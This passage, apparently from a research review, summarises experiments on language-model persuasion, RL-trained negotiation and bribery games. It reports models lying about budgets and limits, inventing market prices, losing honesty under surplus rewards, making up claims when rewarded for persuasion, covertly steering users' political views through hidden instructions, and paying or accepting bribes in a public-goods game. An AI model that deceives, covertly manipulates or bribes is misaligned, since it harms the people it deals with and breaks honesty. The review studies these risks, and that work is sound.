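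| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The 56 elite debaters included four world champions. They chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours on research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Afterwards, 43 of them returned for eight hours of coaching. They could practise against the AI, see how far each of their old conversations had moved the other person, and read what the AI would have said instead. Coaching raised their effect by only about one point, which could be chance. (The lead of 4.1 comes from a comparison within the coaching study. The equivalent figure before coaching was 6.0.)

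The AI lost its lead over the coached debaters when the researchers held it to roughly their message length and speed. The measured difference was 0.0 points, with a margin of error of about 1.7. The AI normally wrote 294 words per message and replied in under a second, while the debaters had written 54 words in about 95 seconds.

The restriction also cut the number of checkable factual claims the AI made from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the logarithm of the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, but groups that made more claims may also have differed in other ways. The restriction also limited everything else the AI could do with more words, such as answering each objection in full.

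The number of claims probably doesn't fully explain persuasiveness, since the coached debaters made only four or five per conversation and were still as persuasive as an AI that made 12. Skill may have made up the difference. But in a comparison of persuaders who made equal numbers of claims, humans were only 1.4 points ahead, which could be chance.

Listening didn't seem to work better than giving facts. In 71% of their conversations, human persuaders said they had relied more on stories, the other person's values or open questions than on facts. These conversations were no more persuasive than the others, and the AI outperformed them by 6.0 points. Because the persuaders chose their own approach, this doesn't isolate the effect of listening, but it gives no sign that reading the other person better would have made the AI more persuasive.

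A final study measured donations instead of opinions. People talked either to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children, and could then donate any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. Compared with a control chat, Claude raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence. The stakes were low, and canvassers may be much better in person than in a chat window, but donations of real money are harder to dismiss than opinions rated on a slider.

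Most of these effects faded. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect was no longer detectable. About four and a half months after the donation study, neither Claude nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation.

### What the models had learned beforehand

Hackenburg and colleagues did not train any of these models to persuade. They prompted the models to argue by providing information or, in the donation study, to explain concretely what a donation achieves. But Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI had already trained the models extensively to follow instructions and hold conversations, so the success rates don't show what a model with only pretraining could do.

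In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested 19 models on 76,977 people in Britain. Some were open models that the researchers had tuned lightly, using 100,000 examples of ordinary dialogue and nothing specific to persuasion. Two of these, the 8- and 405-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1, moved opinions by 7.3 points on average. Commercial models with full post-training averaged 9.8 points. The comparison is rough because the models differ in other ways, but it suggests that much of the ability to persuade comes from pretraining.

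General post-training still affects persuasiveness. Two versions of GPT-4o, released at different times but apparently the same size, differed by 3.5 points in a direct comparison, more than the researchers would expect from a hundredfold increase in pretraining compute. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) found in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* that models from four companies beat standard campaign advertisements, with Claude models the most persuasive and Grok the least.

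Whether a model uses its ability to persuade depends on its disposition. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) told models to argue for or against a conspiracy theory that the other person was unsure about. Several models could substantially move belief in either direction, but GPT-5.2 almost always refused to promote a conspiracy.

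### What persuasion training adds

In 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues also tried to make the lightly tuned Llama models more persuasive by training them to imitate 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from an earlier experiment. This added 0.26 points, which could be due to chance. Models had also learned little from imitation in the string task described earlier, where RL worked much better.

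The researchers got better results with a second model, called a reward model, which they trained on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. The persuader wrote at least 12 possible replies on each turn, and the software sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This added 2.32 points to the Llama models' 7.3, an improvement of about a third.

This shows what RL would have to work with, though it isn't RL, because the persuader never changes. More persuasive replies already appeared among a dozen samples, so RL with the same reward could presumably make them the model's usual replies, which would be elicitation in Li and Liu's sense. For commercial models the gain was only 0.63 points. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models write more uniform replies, which leaves less to choose between. That lack of variety would also slow RL.

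Telling models to provide facts and evidence added 2.29 points compared with telling them to be as persuasive as possible, about the same gain as the reward model produced. Seven other strategies, including storytelling and appeals to the other person's moral values, were less persuasive.

By contrast, personalisation added only 0.43 points. The researchers gave models the person's initial opinion and the reasons for it, and in some versions also nine details such as age and party. No version added more than one point. This shows only that knowing more about the person in advance adds little when a model can already respond to what they say, so responding may still help.

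Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, applied RL directly. They drew on Bayesian persuasion, an economic theory about how much to reveal to someone who knows that you want something. Suppose that 30% of building designs are safe, and an official approves a design if he thinks it is at least 50% likely to be safe. If an applicant reveals everything, 30% of designs are approved. But if the applicant commits to a test that passes all safe designs and three sevenths of unsafe ones, 60% of designs pass, and half of those are safe. The official will approve all 60%, even if he fully understands the test. The applicant has doubled the number of approvals without lying, by choosing how much the official learns.

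In Cheng and You's training, one language model wrote a message and another, which stayed fixed, read it and chose how far to agree with a claim. The reward was

r = v(a, ω) − v̂(μ₀)

where v(a, ω) is the sender's payoff when the reader takes position a and the true state of affairs is ω, and v̂(μ₀) is what the sender could expect from the reader's initial beliefs μ₀ alone. A message that changes nothing therefore earns about zero. Cheng and You study single messages as well as exchanges over several rounds. After RL, a model with only 3 billion parameters persuaded about as well as much larger models, and the improvement carried over to readers based on other models.

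This is the most direct evidence that RL can improve persuasion, but it comes from persuading language models, not people. The small model may have learned what sways language models in general, and testing it on several of them wouldn't rule that out. Cheng and You asked 45 people to check whether the reader's changes of mind were reasonable, and they mostly were. However, the persuader in those conversations was DeepSeek-R1, not the small model trained with RL.

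### Eight weeks of quiet argument

The evidence so far comes from people who had agreed to discuss a topic. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested persuasion on people who had not. They built a general-purpose chatbot using DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5, and 3,160 people used it for everyday tasks. For some of them, the chatbot had hidden instructions to argue against the person's view of universal basic income whenever the subject could come up naturally. Another group used an ordinary version and then had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

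Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while the one open conversation moved it by 0.36. In a vote on a basic income of $1,500 a month, the covert persuasion would have shifted the result by about 1 percentage point, which could be chance, and the open conversation would have shifted it by about 21 points.

Lack of opportunity explains part of the difference. The chatbot brought up basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people it was supposed to persuade never encountered the subject. This happened even though Velez and colleagues had picked an issue with many natural openings and added economic news and suggested topics to create more. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that the impressive results in studies have not carried over to the real world, and a shortage of openings may be one reason.

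But it can't be the only reason. The instructions raised the share of people who heard at least one argument for the assigned side by 51 percentage points. If the instructions affected opinion only through those arguments, the effect on the people who heard them was about 0.034 / 0.51, or 0.07 standard deviations. That is still a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. People whose habits created more openings heard more than twice as many arguments as other people but were no more persuaded.

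The covert arguments were also shorter, with a median of 54 words about basic income per conversation, compared with 212 in the open version. A chatbot that has to persuade people unnoticed can't use the volume of information that seems to make models persuasive. It has to find the right moment to say something that matters to the person, which is closer to what the agent would have to do with a reluctant official. The chatbot wasn't always tactful. A separate model checked whether each mention of basic income sounded natural, and the software deleted closing paragraphs that seemed forced. Even with this help, people rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

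Models may still be able to persuade people covertly. Velez and colleagues deliberately kept the instructions restrained and did not train the models for the task. Participants also knew they were in a study and might encounter persuasive information. A company that used RL to reward models for changing people's opinions over weeks might do better, though it would need far more conversations per success than any experiment described here.

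### Supplying information and reading a person

A persuader can give people facts and arguments they haven't heard, or work out what a particular person needs to hear. Current models seem to succeed mostly by supplying facts and arguments. Hackenburg and colleagues also found in 2025 that a fixed 200-word message from GPT-4o moved opinions by 6.1 points, while a conversation added another 2.9. A text that couldn't adapt to its reader could therefore achieve about two thirds of the effect. The remaining third includes any benefit from adapting, but also the benefit of saying more.

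Answering questions lies somewhere in between. o3 responded to each worry about marine life, which is a kind of adaptation, but only after the other person raised it. A persuader with many arguments and a talkative partner has little need to ask probing questions.

How well a model can argue for the permit depends on why the official is hesitating. If he simply doesn't know that the design meets the fire code, a model that can find and explain the relevant facts will probably do well. If he has a worry that he won't mention, sending more documents may give him new reasons to refuse, as the facts about proposal B did in the game.

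Models already seem to persuade people with information often enough for RL to strengthen the skill. In the 2026 experiments, 48% of people who initially opposed a policy supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to human persuaders, depending on the group of persuaders. Some would have switched anyway, but at rates like these, almost every group of 16 attempts would include successes to reward.

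Rewarding a model for changing minds may also encourage it to make things up. Hackenburg and colleagues found that accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, and that people could hardly tell which persuaders were inaccurate. In the 2025 experiments, the training and prompts that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect, from manipulation, which deceives them. A reward for changing minds would reinforce both, so a model like o3, which already invents turbines and kelp funds, could learn to invent things more often.

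RL with cooperative people may do little to teach a model to work out what they are thinking. In the role-playing games, o3 won about half the time while asking almost nothing, so most of its rewarded attempts would contain no questions. If the few questions it asked appeared as often in failures as in successes, training would not make them more common. Asking first would earn more reward than telling everything only if some of the people in training behaved like the rational bot, answering the model's questions and turning it down when it said too much.

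## What reinforcement learning changes in negotiation

A buyer who tells the seller her budget will usually end up paying all of it, so a model can't succeed in a negotiation just by supplying plenty of information, as it often can when arguing for an opinion. In 2026 several teams used RL to train models to negotiate and tested each model before and after training. These comparisons are the most direct evidence so far of what RL adds to a social skill.

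The models in these studies had all gone through instruction tuning before RL, so "untrained" below means untrained in negotiation. The earlier tuning makes it harder to tell whether RL made a model more competent or only less agreeable. One way to find out is to tell the untrained model to bargain hard, spelling out the tactics, and see how much better the RL-trained model still does.

### A bottle of cologne

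Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained one language model to buy products from another. The products came from Amazon listings, 802 for training and 128 for testing. The buyer had a private budget B, the seller had a private cost C, and both could see the list price. Both models began as copies of Qwen3-30B, but only the buyer was trained. They had six rounds to agree, and the buyer wrote first in each. Every message contained private reasoning, a few words to the other side and a formal action such as an offer. The software blocked sales below C, so the buyer couldn't profit from the seller mistakenly accepting a loss.

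If the two agree on a price P, the buyer's reward is

R = (B − P) / |B − C|

with anything below −1 or above 1 cut off at those values. When the budget exceeds the cost, B − C is the surplus, and R is the share of it that the buyer keeps. No deal earns 0. An offer above the budget ends the negotiation and earns −1, and so does a badly formatted message. For some products the cost exceeds the budget. Since the seller can't go below C, any deal then gives the buyer −1, and walking away is the best it can do.

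One test product was a bottle of cologne with a list price of $70, a budget of $56 and a cost of $23.24, which leaves a surplus of $32.76. A buyer earns 0 for paying $56 and 26 / 32.76, or about 0.79, for paying $30.

Each dollar off the price adds about 0.03 to the reward, so negotiating is much easier to learn than getting a permit, where the reward is 1 or 0. The buyer doesn't have to find a complete strategy by chance. If it opens at $50 in one attempt and $45 in another, and the second ends in a lower price, RL can favour the lower opening.

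In each training iteration the buyer made eight attempts at each of 64 products, or 512 negotiations in all. Liu and colleagues divide the 60 iterations into four phases:

- **Iterations 0 to 12.** The buyer starts out opening close to its budget. It quickly learns to open much lower, and its reward rises.
- **Iterations 12 to 20.** The openings become so low that the seller keeps refusing, and the share of negotiations that end in a deal falls to its lowest point. The reward stalls.
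- **Iterations 20 to 30.** The buyer opens a little higher, and deals recover.
- **Iterations 30 to 60.** The openings fall again, but this time about 90% of the negotiations where a deal is possible still end in one.

The buyer's average earnings stall in the second phase because it keeps a larger share of the surplus but in fewer negotiations. A buyer that keeps 40% of the surplus in 90% of its negotiations earns 0.36 on average, the same as one that keeps 80% in 45% of them.

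In the last phase, lower opening offers no longer cause a deadlock, so something else about the buyer must have improved. Liu and colleagues think it was persuasion, but the buyer may also have learned when to raise its offer, and they didn't test the buyer with the words removed from its messages.

The two transcripts for the cologne show how large the change was. Before RL, the buyer opened at $50, the seller asked for $60, and the buyer offered $56, which it called its maximum budget. The seller accepted. In its private reasoning, the buyer wrote that it wanted the lowest possible price, but it also wrongly claimed that $60 was within a budget of $56.

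After RL, the buyer opened at $10 and said money was tight. The seller replied that it couldn't go below $30, although its cost was $23.24. The buyer offered $25, the seller asked for $35, and the buyer offered $30 and said it could go no higher. This was false, since it had another $26 to spend. The seller accepted.

I don't see much sophisticated persuasion in this exchange. The buyer claims to have little money, calls one offer fair and invents a limit. Most of the saving probably comes from anchoring, since an opening offer of $10 makes $30 look like a large concession.

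The first phase therefore looks mostly like a change of disposition. The untrained model could write "$10" instead of "$50" without understanding the seller. Getting out of the deadlock is better evidence of competence, because the buyer had to learn how far it could push before the seller gave up.

Liu and colleagues had a partial baseline. In the prompt, they told the untrained buyer to get the lowest price it could and warned it against merely reaching its budget. It still paid the full $56, so a general instruction to bargain wasn't enough. They report no test of a prompt that named the tactics, such as opening far below the budget, keeping the budget secret and raising offers slowly.

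The trained buyer also did better against sellers it had never met. The table shows the average reward on the test products:

| Seller | Untrained buyer | Trained buyer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same model as in training | 0.01 | 0.77 |
| GPT-5.4 | −0.27 | 0.41 |
| Told to beg for a better price | −0.02 | 0.70 |
| Told to insult the buyer | −0.16 | 0.50 |
| Told to refuse almost every offer | −0.37 | 0.12 |

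For comparison, GPT-5.4 as a buyer earned 0.40 against the seller from training and 0.18 against another GPT-5.4. The 30-billion-parameter model had evidently learned more than the quirks of one seller. But its advantage shrank as the seller became tougher, and a reluctant official may be more like the seller in the last row of the table than the one in the first.

### Learning to open low and learning to hold out

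RL alone doesn't always teach a model to open with a low offer. In *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators*, Hua, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on six games with a method they call SocialRL. One game uses listings from Craigslist, a website for second-hand goods. The buyer has a private target price, and scores 0 for paying the listing price and 1 for paying the target or less. RL alone didn't improve the model at this game because it hardly ever tried opening low. RL helped only after the researchers had trained the model on examples of negotiations.

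The next table separates the two steps. It puts the buyer's offers on a scale where 0 is the target price and 1 is the listing price, so a negative number is an offer below the target.

| Buyer | 1st offer | 2nd offer | 3rd offer | Opens below target | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Untrained | 0.04 | 0.35 | 0.41 | 3% | 0.32 |
| After examples | −1.21 | −0.30 | −0.08 | 71% | 0.40 |
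| After examples and RL | −1.48 | −0.73 | −0.22 | 78% | 0.58 |

The examples account for nearly all of the rise in how often the buyer opened low, from 3% to 71%, and RL added only seven percentage points. But the examples produced only about 30% of the improvement in the score, and RL produced the rest. RL mainly changed the later offers. A buyer that has merely copied the low opening gives up most of that advantage in its second offer, while the RL-trained buyer concedes more slowly and more often says that an offer is final.

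One item was listed at $275, and the buyer's target was $209. The untrained buyer opened at $209 and paid $275. The trained buyer offered $150 and then $165, rejected an offer of $250, and paid $190.

The examples also taught the buyer not to mention its own target price. The share of its messages that did so fell from 52.7% before training to 1.0% afterwards. References to what similar items cost elsewhere rose from 3.7% of messages to 29.6%. The game contains no information about other prices, so the model made some of these up.

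This is a clear case of RL needing a model to produce a behavior at least occasionally before it can reinforce it, as in the experiment with the line from *Forrest Gump*. Prompting the model to open low might have worked as well as the examples with much less effort, but Hua and colleagues report no such test. It is also unclear why the buyer in the cologne experiment learned to open low without any examples. That buyer was a much larger model, but the games also differed in other ways.

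RL worked without examples in four of the six games, and much of its effect was to make models give in less. In one game, two players divide some books, hats and balls, each of which has a private value to each player. In one negotiation, hats and balls were worth 5 points each to the model and books were worth nothing, but the untrained model settled for a single book after meeting some resistance. Untrained models explicitly rejected an offer in at most 3% of their actions. RL raised this to about 14% in the dividing game and 20% in a game about a job contract.

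An assistant that almost never says no is too inclined to agree, but the trained models also had to judge which offers to refuse. Training on examples didn't teach them this. In a game where two campers divide food, water and firewood, it raised the share of games in which the model conceded too much from 17.3% to 29.4%, while RL brought that share down to 13.6%.

### What carries over from one game to another

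Hua and colleagues found that training on one game helped unevenly with the others. If RL taught a model to work out what other people want, that training should help with most of them.

Training on either of the two price games, Craigslist and Marketplace, improved the score in the other. Training on Craigslist raised the Marketplace score from 0.17 to 0.49, and training on Marketplace raised the Craigslist score from 0.32 to 0.50. But the model trained on Marketplace, which scored 0.84 in that game, did slightly worse than the untrained model in dividing items, dividing supplies and scheduling meetings, and clearly worse in the job negotiation. Training on the scheduling game roughly halved the Craigslist score, to 0.17. Training on the job negotiation, in which the two sides have to settle five issues, was more useful, bringing small gains in four of the five other games.

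Haggling over a number carried over best. A buyer who has learned to open low and concede slowly can use that tactic with almost any seller, whatever the seller thinks or wants.

Training on several games in turn gave more encouraging results. Hua and colleagues trained a single model on all six games, in an order based on which games had helped which, and it averaged 0.63. An order chosen to go against that evidence gave 0.56. In the better order, the model's scheduling score rose from 0.62 to 0.76 while it was practising the two dividing games, so some of what it learned must have been fairly general, perhaps a willingness to refuse a poor offer. Sotopia-RL (2025) trained social behaviour through open-ended conversations instead of games. This might carry over more widely, but an open-ended conversation has no price or contract that a program can use to calculate a reward.

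Hua and colleagues also tested whether thinking about the other side helps. They had the model write down what its counterpart wanted, choose a move, and then predict the reply. When they asked for these steps in the prompt, the average score over four games fell from 0.45 to 0.35. When they trained the model without RL on examples from GPT-5.2, the score rose to 0.55 with examples that included these steps, compared with 0.50 with examples that showed only the moves.

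Predicting a counterpart's next move seems to matter more for getting a good deal than identifying its preferences. The untrained model identified preferences correctly 62% of the time, but predicted the next move correctly only about 54% of the time. Training improved the predictions of the next move by around 30 percentage points and the identification of preferences much less. Across the trained versions, those that were better at predicting the next move also got better deals, whereas accuracy about preferences made little difference. This is only a correlation, but it makes sense, because knowing that an official worries about the neighbour is useful to an agent mainly if it can also tell how he will react to an email that mentions her.

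### Knowing what the other side wants and giving it away

A model can even do worse when it is told what the other side wants. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026), two copies of Qwen3-235B negotiated the sale of a car. They had to settle ten terms, including price, colour, warranty and delivery date. Some agents received a ranked list of the other side's priorities.

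Giving the list to the seller alone didn't help the seller. It should have been a big advantage, because a seller who knows that the buyer badly wants a luxury interior can offer it in return for a higher price. On a scale where 0 is as good as walking away and 1 is ideal, the buyer's average result rose from 0.65 to 0.72, while the seller's fell from 0.45 to 0.40, a drop that could be due to chance.

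The agents had understood the list, since by the middle of the negotiation the informed buyers' statements about the seller's main priorities were right more than 70% of the time. But agents tended to give the other side what it wanted without getting anything in return. When sellers gave up the car model or interior they preferred, the final price was within about $1,000 of what it was when buyers gave up theirs. The first price mentioned predicted the final price far better than either side's priorities did.

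Cosentino and colleagues then prompted both agents to name, before each offer, something to give up and something to ask for in return. When both sides knew each other's priorities, the share of negotiations that failed rose from 13% to 20%, and the deals came no closer to the best ones available. Since both agents got the prompt, this doesn't show whether it would help one side against the other. It does suggest that agreeableness isn't the only problem. The agents could propose a sensible exchange, but they couldn't reconcile it with the other side's last proposal.

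Models also do little to find out what the other side wants. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) found that active listening and empathetic probing made up about 30% of the strategies people used in negotiations, but less than 5% of those language models used. RL on prices alone is unlikely to change this. The trained buyer of the cologne only asked the seller whether it would take a certain price, and had no reason to ask anything else.

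### How much the starting model contributes

Contracts with many terms give RL a chance to teach this missing skill, because both sides can gain from a good exchange. In *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?*, Tabacof and Joglekar (2026) cite the car experiment as a reason for using RL and train four sizes of Google's Gemma 4 model to sell. Each contract had seven to ten terms. On some, such as the price, one side's gain was the other's loss, while on the rest the two sides may have cared about different things. A seller scored from 0 for its worst possible contract to 1 for its best, and −0.3 for no deal.

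They trained each model size at two learning rates, which set how much each training step changes the model. Every seller then took part in the same 1,152 negotiations against two buyers not used in training, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6-Terra.

| Size of seller | Untrained | After RL, standard rate | After RL, triple rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2.3 billion | 0.422 | 0.424 | 0.460 |
| 4.5 billion | 0.429 | 0.453 | 0.518 |
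| 12 billion | 0.525 | 0.588 | 0.601 |
| 31 billion | 0.542 | 0.620 | 0.623 |

At the standard rate, the gain grows steadily with model size, from 0.001 for the smallest model to 0.078 for the largest. The smallest model barely changed during that training, so its result is weak evidence that small models have little for RL to bring out. At triple the rate, it gained 0.037, and the second smallest gained 0.089, more than any other model. A model that seems unable to learn a social skill may need different training settings. The pattern across sizes is also uncertain because Tabacof and Joglekar trained each version only once, and the two smaller models have a different architecture from the larger ones.

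The first column matters as much as the others. When Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6-Terra played the seller, they scored 0.515 and 0.504, so the untrained 12-billion model was already level with them. After RL at the triple rate it led Claude by 0.086. Someone who saw only that comparison might give RL the credit for all of it, though about 0.01 was there from the start. (In the cologne experiment, by contrast, the untrained buyer earned almost nothing, so practically the whole result came from training.)

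Anchoring appeared again. Before RL, the 12-billion-parameter model named specific terms in its first message in 2.4% of negotiations. After RL at the triple rate, it did so in 76.6%, and the terms strongly favoured the seller. Anchoring can't fully explain the improvement, because the 4.5-billion-parameter model improved the most and named specific terms in its first message in only 20.7% of negotiations.

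The sellers improved mostly by claiming a larger share of the value. For the two larger models, at least three quarters of the gain came from terms like the price. At the standard rate, the buyer lost about 90% of what the seller gained, so the total value of the deals hardly rose. At the triple rate, the buyer lost about half of what the seller gained, so the total value rose more. This is some evidence that the sellers also learned to make better exchanges, a competence that the car negotiators lacked.

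Tabacof and Joglekar also trained the smallest model at ten times the standard rate. It gained 0.050 overall, apparently more than at the triple rate, but this average is misleading because the model gained 0.112 against GPT-5.6-Terra and nothing against Claude Sonnet 5. Its buyers in training had been two other GPT models. More than half of its messages began with "I appreciate", and in the negotiations that failed it repeated the same refusal to concede in every message. Ryle would have called this repetition drill. The 31-billion model at the triple rate showed no such difference in gains between the two buyers.

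Tabacof and Joglekar lean towards the view that RL elicits strategies the model already has, and suggest that larger models have more of them to elicit. The results fit this view, but the study did not include a comparison with a model prompted to bargain hard or with a scripted seller. They point out that testing a script that makes one fixed offer and waits for the buyer to accept would show how much of the score requires no skill.

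RL can make a model concede more in a negotiation. Tabacof and Joglekar mention an experiment in which Bergemann and colleagues (2026) trained models with 8 and 14 billion parameters to haggle over a single issue. RL restored the rate of deals but reduced the surplus that the model kept. Presumably, RL corrects whatever loses the most reward at the time, and a model that fails to close deals can get more reward by conceding more.

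### Misleading the other side, with and without profit

The trained buyer of the cologne lied about its limit and got a good price. Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen studied how honesty and profit are related in *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026). In each round of their game, the buyer and the seller each name a price and send a message at the same time. If the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's, they trade at the midpoint of the two prices. In some negotiations, one side knows both limits, while the other knows its own limit and a range for its opponent's.

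Economic theory predicts that the better-informed side will take most of the surplus. Miceli-Barone and colleagues tested five untrained models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, each playing against itself. But with all five, the informed side got only between 28% and 42% of the surplus.

This wasn't because the informed models were too honest. Another model rated their honesty from 0 (outright lies) to 4 (helping the other side even at their own expense), and they averaged between 1.0 and 1.3, where 1 means misleading but technically true. For example, a Claude Sonnet 4.6 seller that could have accepted $1.29 for a bag of rice offered it for $1.95 and called this a fair price. Some of the models in *LLM Rationalis?* lied outright, claiming to have other offers that didn't exist.

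The models misled their opponents but didn't bargain hard, so their dishonesty gained them nothing. A side that didn't know its opponent's limit opened beyond it about two thirds of the time because it was guessing from a range, and this worked like a tough opening. The side that knew the limit opened more modestly and conceded more.

Miceli-Barone and colleagues then used RL on Qwen3-8B, a small open model, with a reward based on its share of the surplus and not on honesty. Training it as a buyer moved the price in its favour by about 45% of the surplus and lowered its honesty by 0.35 points on the same scale. Training it as a seller moved the price in its favour by 35% or 47% of the surplus, depending on the RL algorithm, and lowered its honesty by 0.44 or 0.72 points. The more aggressive seller charged so much that, on average, the untrained buyer paid more than its own limit. That seller's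 rate of closing deals also fell by 28 percentage points.

These effects are large, but they don't show that RL taught a model to use information it had previously wasted. Before training, Qwen3-8B was not at a disadvantage when it was better informed, though the five other models oddly were.

The researchers also removed the messages, a test that was not done in the cologne experiment. Without them, the trained buyer's price advantage fell from 22% of the surplus to about 1%. The trained seller kept its high prices, but the share of negotiations that ended in a deal fell from 63% to 2.5%. So the messages mattered for both roles, even though many of the seller's were bland pleasantries. This makes it more plausible that the cologne buyer had learned some persuasion, although in this experiment part of the messages' effect was to mislead.

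When one model learned both roles by playing against itself, the combined result for buyer and seller was worse. Prices moved towards the seller instead of settling on an even split, and fewer negotiations succeeded. In one version, the total value of the deals fell from 90% to 83% of what was available.

The loss of honesty looks like a change in disposition, since untrained models already know how to mislead. The better prices could come from a change in disposition or from greater skill. Miceli-Barone and colleagues compared the trained and untrained models under the same prompt, so it's hard to tell whether instructing the untrained models to hold out for a better price would have had a similar effect.

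### Harder prompts and human opponents

The prompts in these studies didn't turn an untrained model into a good negotiator, but none of them mentioned the simple tactics that models later learned through RL. An instruction to negotiate more aggressively did help in the simplified version of Risk described earlier, so prompts can make a fair difference when the problem is timidity.

I suspect a good prompt would reproduce the low opening and the secrecy about the budget almost completely, because both are easy to state and need no judgement. I'm less sure about the slower concessions, and I doubt that a prompt would teach a model to recover from a deadlock or to make exchanges that benefit both sides. If that's right, the models could nearly carry out the most familiar tactics from negotiation books before RL, and they needed RL mainly for the parts that depend on the other side's reactions.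 Testing this would take only the models from before RL, a page of tactical advice and the same opponents.

The other large gap is that none of these teams reports testing its trained model against people, which probably makes the results look better than they should. *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (2026) summarises earlier experiments in which people could easily exploit models by being persistent, and in which models gave way on trades where a person would have held out. A seller played by a model is therefore likely to be easier to bargain down than a person, who may well stop replying after an offer of $10 for a bottle of cologne listed at $70.

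Each of these negotiations also happens only once, between agents that will never meet again. A false final offer has no consequences for the buyer if the seller can't find out that it was false and won't remember it the next time. The official who handles the permit may also handle the next three, and would probably remember a false offer made on the first.

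## Bribery, deception and manipulation of institutions

A buyer's lie about the most it will pay can work on an honest seller, but a bribe only works if the official agrees to take it, keeps quiet and delivers what the money was for, perhaps months later. Court reports and novels describe this in detail, so if descriptive knowledge were enough, a language model should be well prepared for bribery. If carrying out a bribe takes a separate skill, a model without that skill should do badly, because one wrong guess about an official can end the attempt.

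### A payment that buys a smaller fine

*When Transparency Backfires* (Baltaji and Varshney, 2026) had language models play a game about a shared fund. In each of 15 rounds, five players get 10 points each and decide how many to put into the fund, which grows and is paid out equally to everyone. The group does best if all five contribute everything, but each player gains by holding back. One player, the leader, sees the contributions and can fine the others. In two thirds of the 4,320 games, members could also send private payments with a short note, and the leader could accept or reject any it received.

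A player's payoff for the round is

10 − c + ρC − paid + received − fine

where c is the player's own contribution, C is the total in the fund, and ρ is what each player gets back per point in the fund (0.3, 0.5 or 0.7, depending on the game).

The table compares three choices for the fifth player when ρ is 0.5 and the other four contribute all their points. The fines for contributing nothing are the averages in groups of GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, when the leader's only goal was its own earnings. The table assumes that the leader doesn't fine a full contributor.

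| Fifth player's choice | Share of fund | Points kept | Paid to leader | Fine | Fifth player's payoff | Leader's payoff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Contributes 10 | 25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 25 | 25 |
| Contributes nothing | 20 | 10 | 0 | 7.7 | 22.3 | 20 |
| Contributes nothing and bribes the leader | 20 | 10 | 1 | 1.8 | 27.2 | 21 |

The fine makes contributing worthwhile, but a one-point bribe reverses that. The leader does poorly from this bribe, since it would have earned 25 if the member had contributed. The leader gains compared with an honest round only if the bribe exceeds 10ρ points, and the member gains only if the bribe and any remaining fine total less than 10(1 − ρ). Both can gain only when ρ is 0.3, with a bribe of between 3 and 7 points.

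However, refusing wouldn't have earned the leader much more. When leaders turned down an offer, Luna members raised their contributions by only 1.2 to 2.9 points in the next round. With ρ at 0.5, the leader gains about 0.6 to 1.5 points from that increase, roughly the same as the one point offered for leniency.

Some leaders who also had instructions to maximise the group's earnings were lenient too. They fined non-contributors an average of 2.1 points, or 0.4 if the member had offered a payment. Leaders who had to put the group first fined them an average of 2.3 points, or 0.7 after an offer of payment. Fines this low hardly deter anyone, because a member saves between 3 and 7 points by contributing nothing.

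Baltaji and Varshney report that in games with secret payments and one player scripted to bribe the leader every round, the other Luna members offered an average of 0.01 to 0.05 points per round. They don't report how often members made an offer, but payments had to be whole points, so at most about one decision in twenty included one.

Making past payments visible to everyone had the opposite effect to the one a reformer would hope for. In games without the scripted briber, Luna members then offered three to four times as many points. (For games with the scripted briber, the paper's figures conflict, ranging from no change to a sixteenfold rise.)

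Members played by Claude Haiku 5.5, a small Anthropic model, almost never paid the leader, and when they did, Haiku leaders usually fined them more heavily. Yet allowing payments cut earnings by 11.5% in Haiku groups with a self-interested leader, compared with 8.4% in the equivalent Luna groups. Successful bribery can't explain the Haiku loss, which came with lower contributions and higher fines. The fall in Luna's earnings therefore can't be assumed to result from bribery alone.

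Luna members did respond to results. After a payment that brought no fine, they paid again and contributed nothing in 75% to 83% of cases. This is a simple version of noticing whether a tactic works, one of the abilities that live execution requires.

### What the game supplies

An agent that wanted to bribe someone for a building permit would have to work out who decides, whether that person takes bribes and how to raise the subject deniably. In the bribery game, by contrast, the instructions name the leader, list the other players as possible recipients of points and state that notes stay private. A member can bribe the leader by writing a number next to the leader's name, and the leader then gets a form on which to accept or reject each payment.

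The game also removes the danger of offering a bribe, because nobody can call the police and a rejected payment goes back to the sender. Every unscripted player in a group is the same model, so a Luna member always faces a Luna leader and never has to tell a corruptible official from an honest one.

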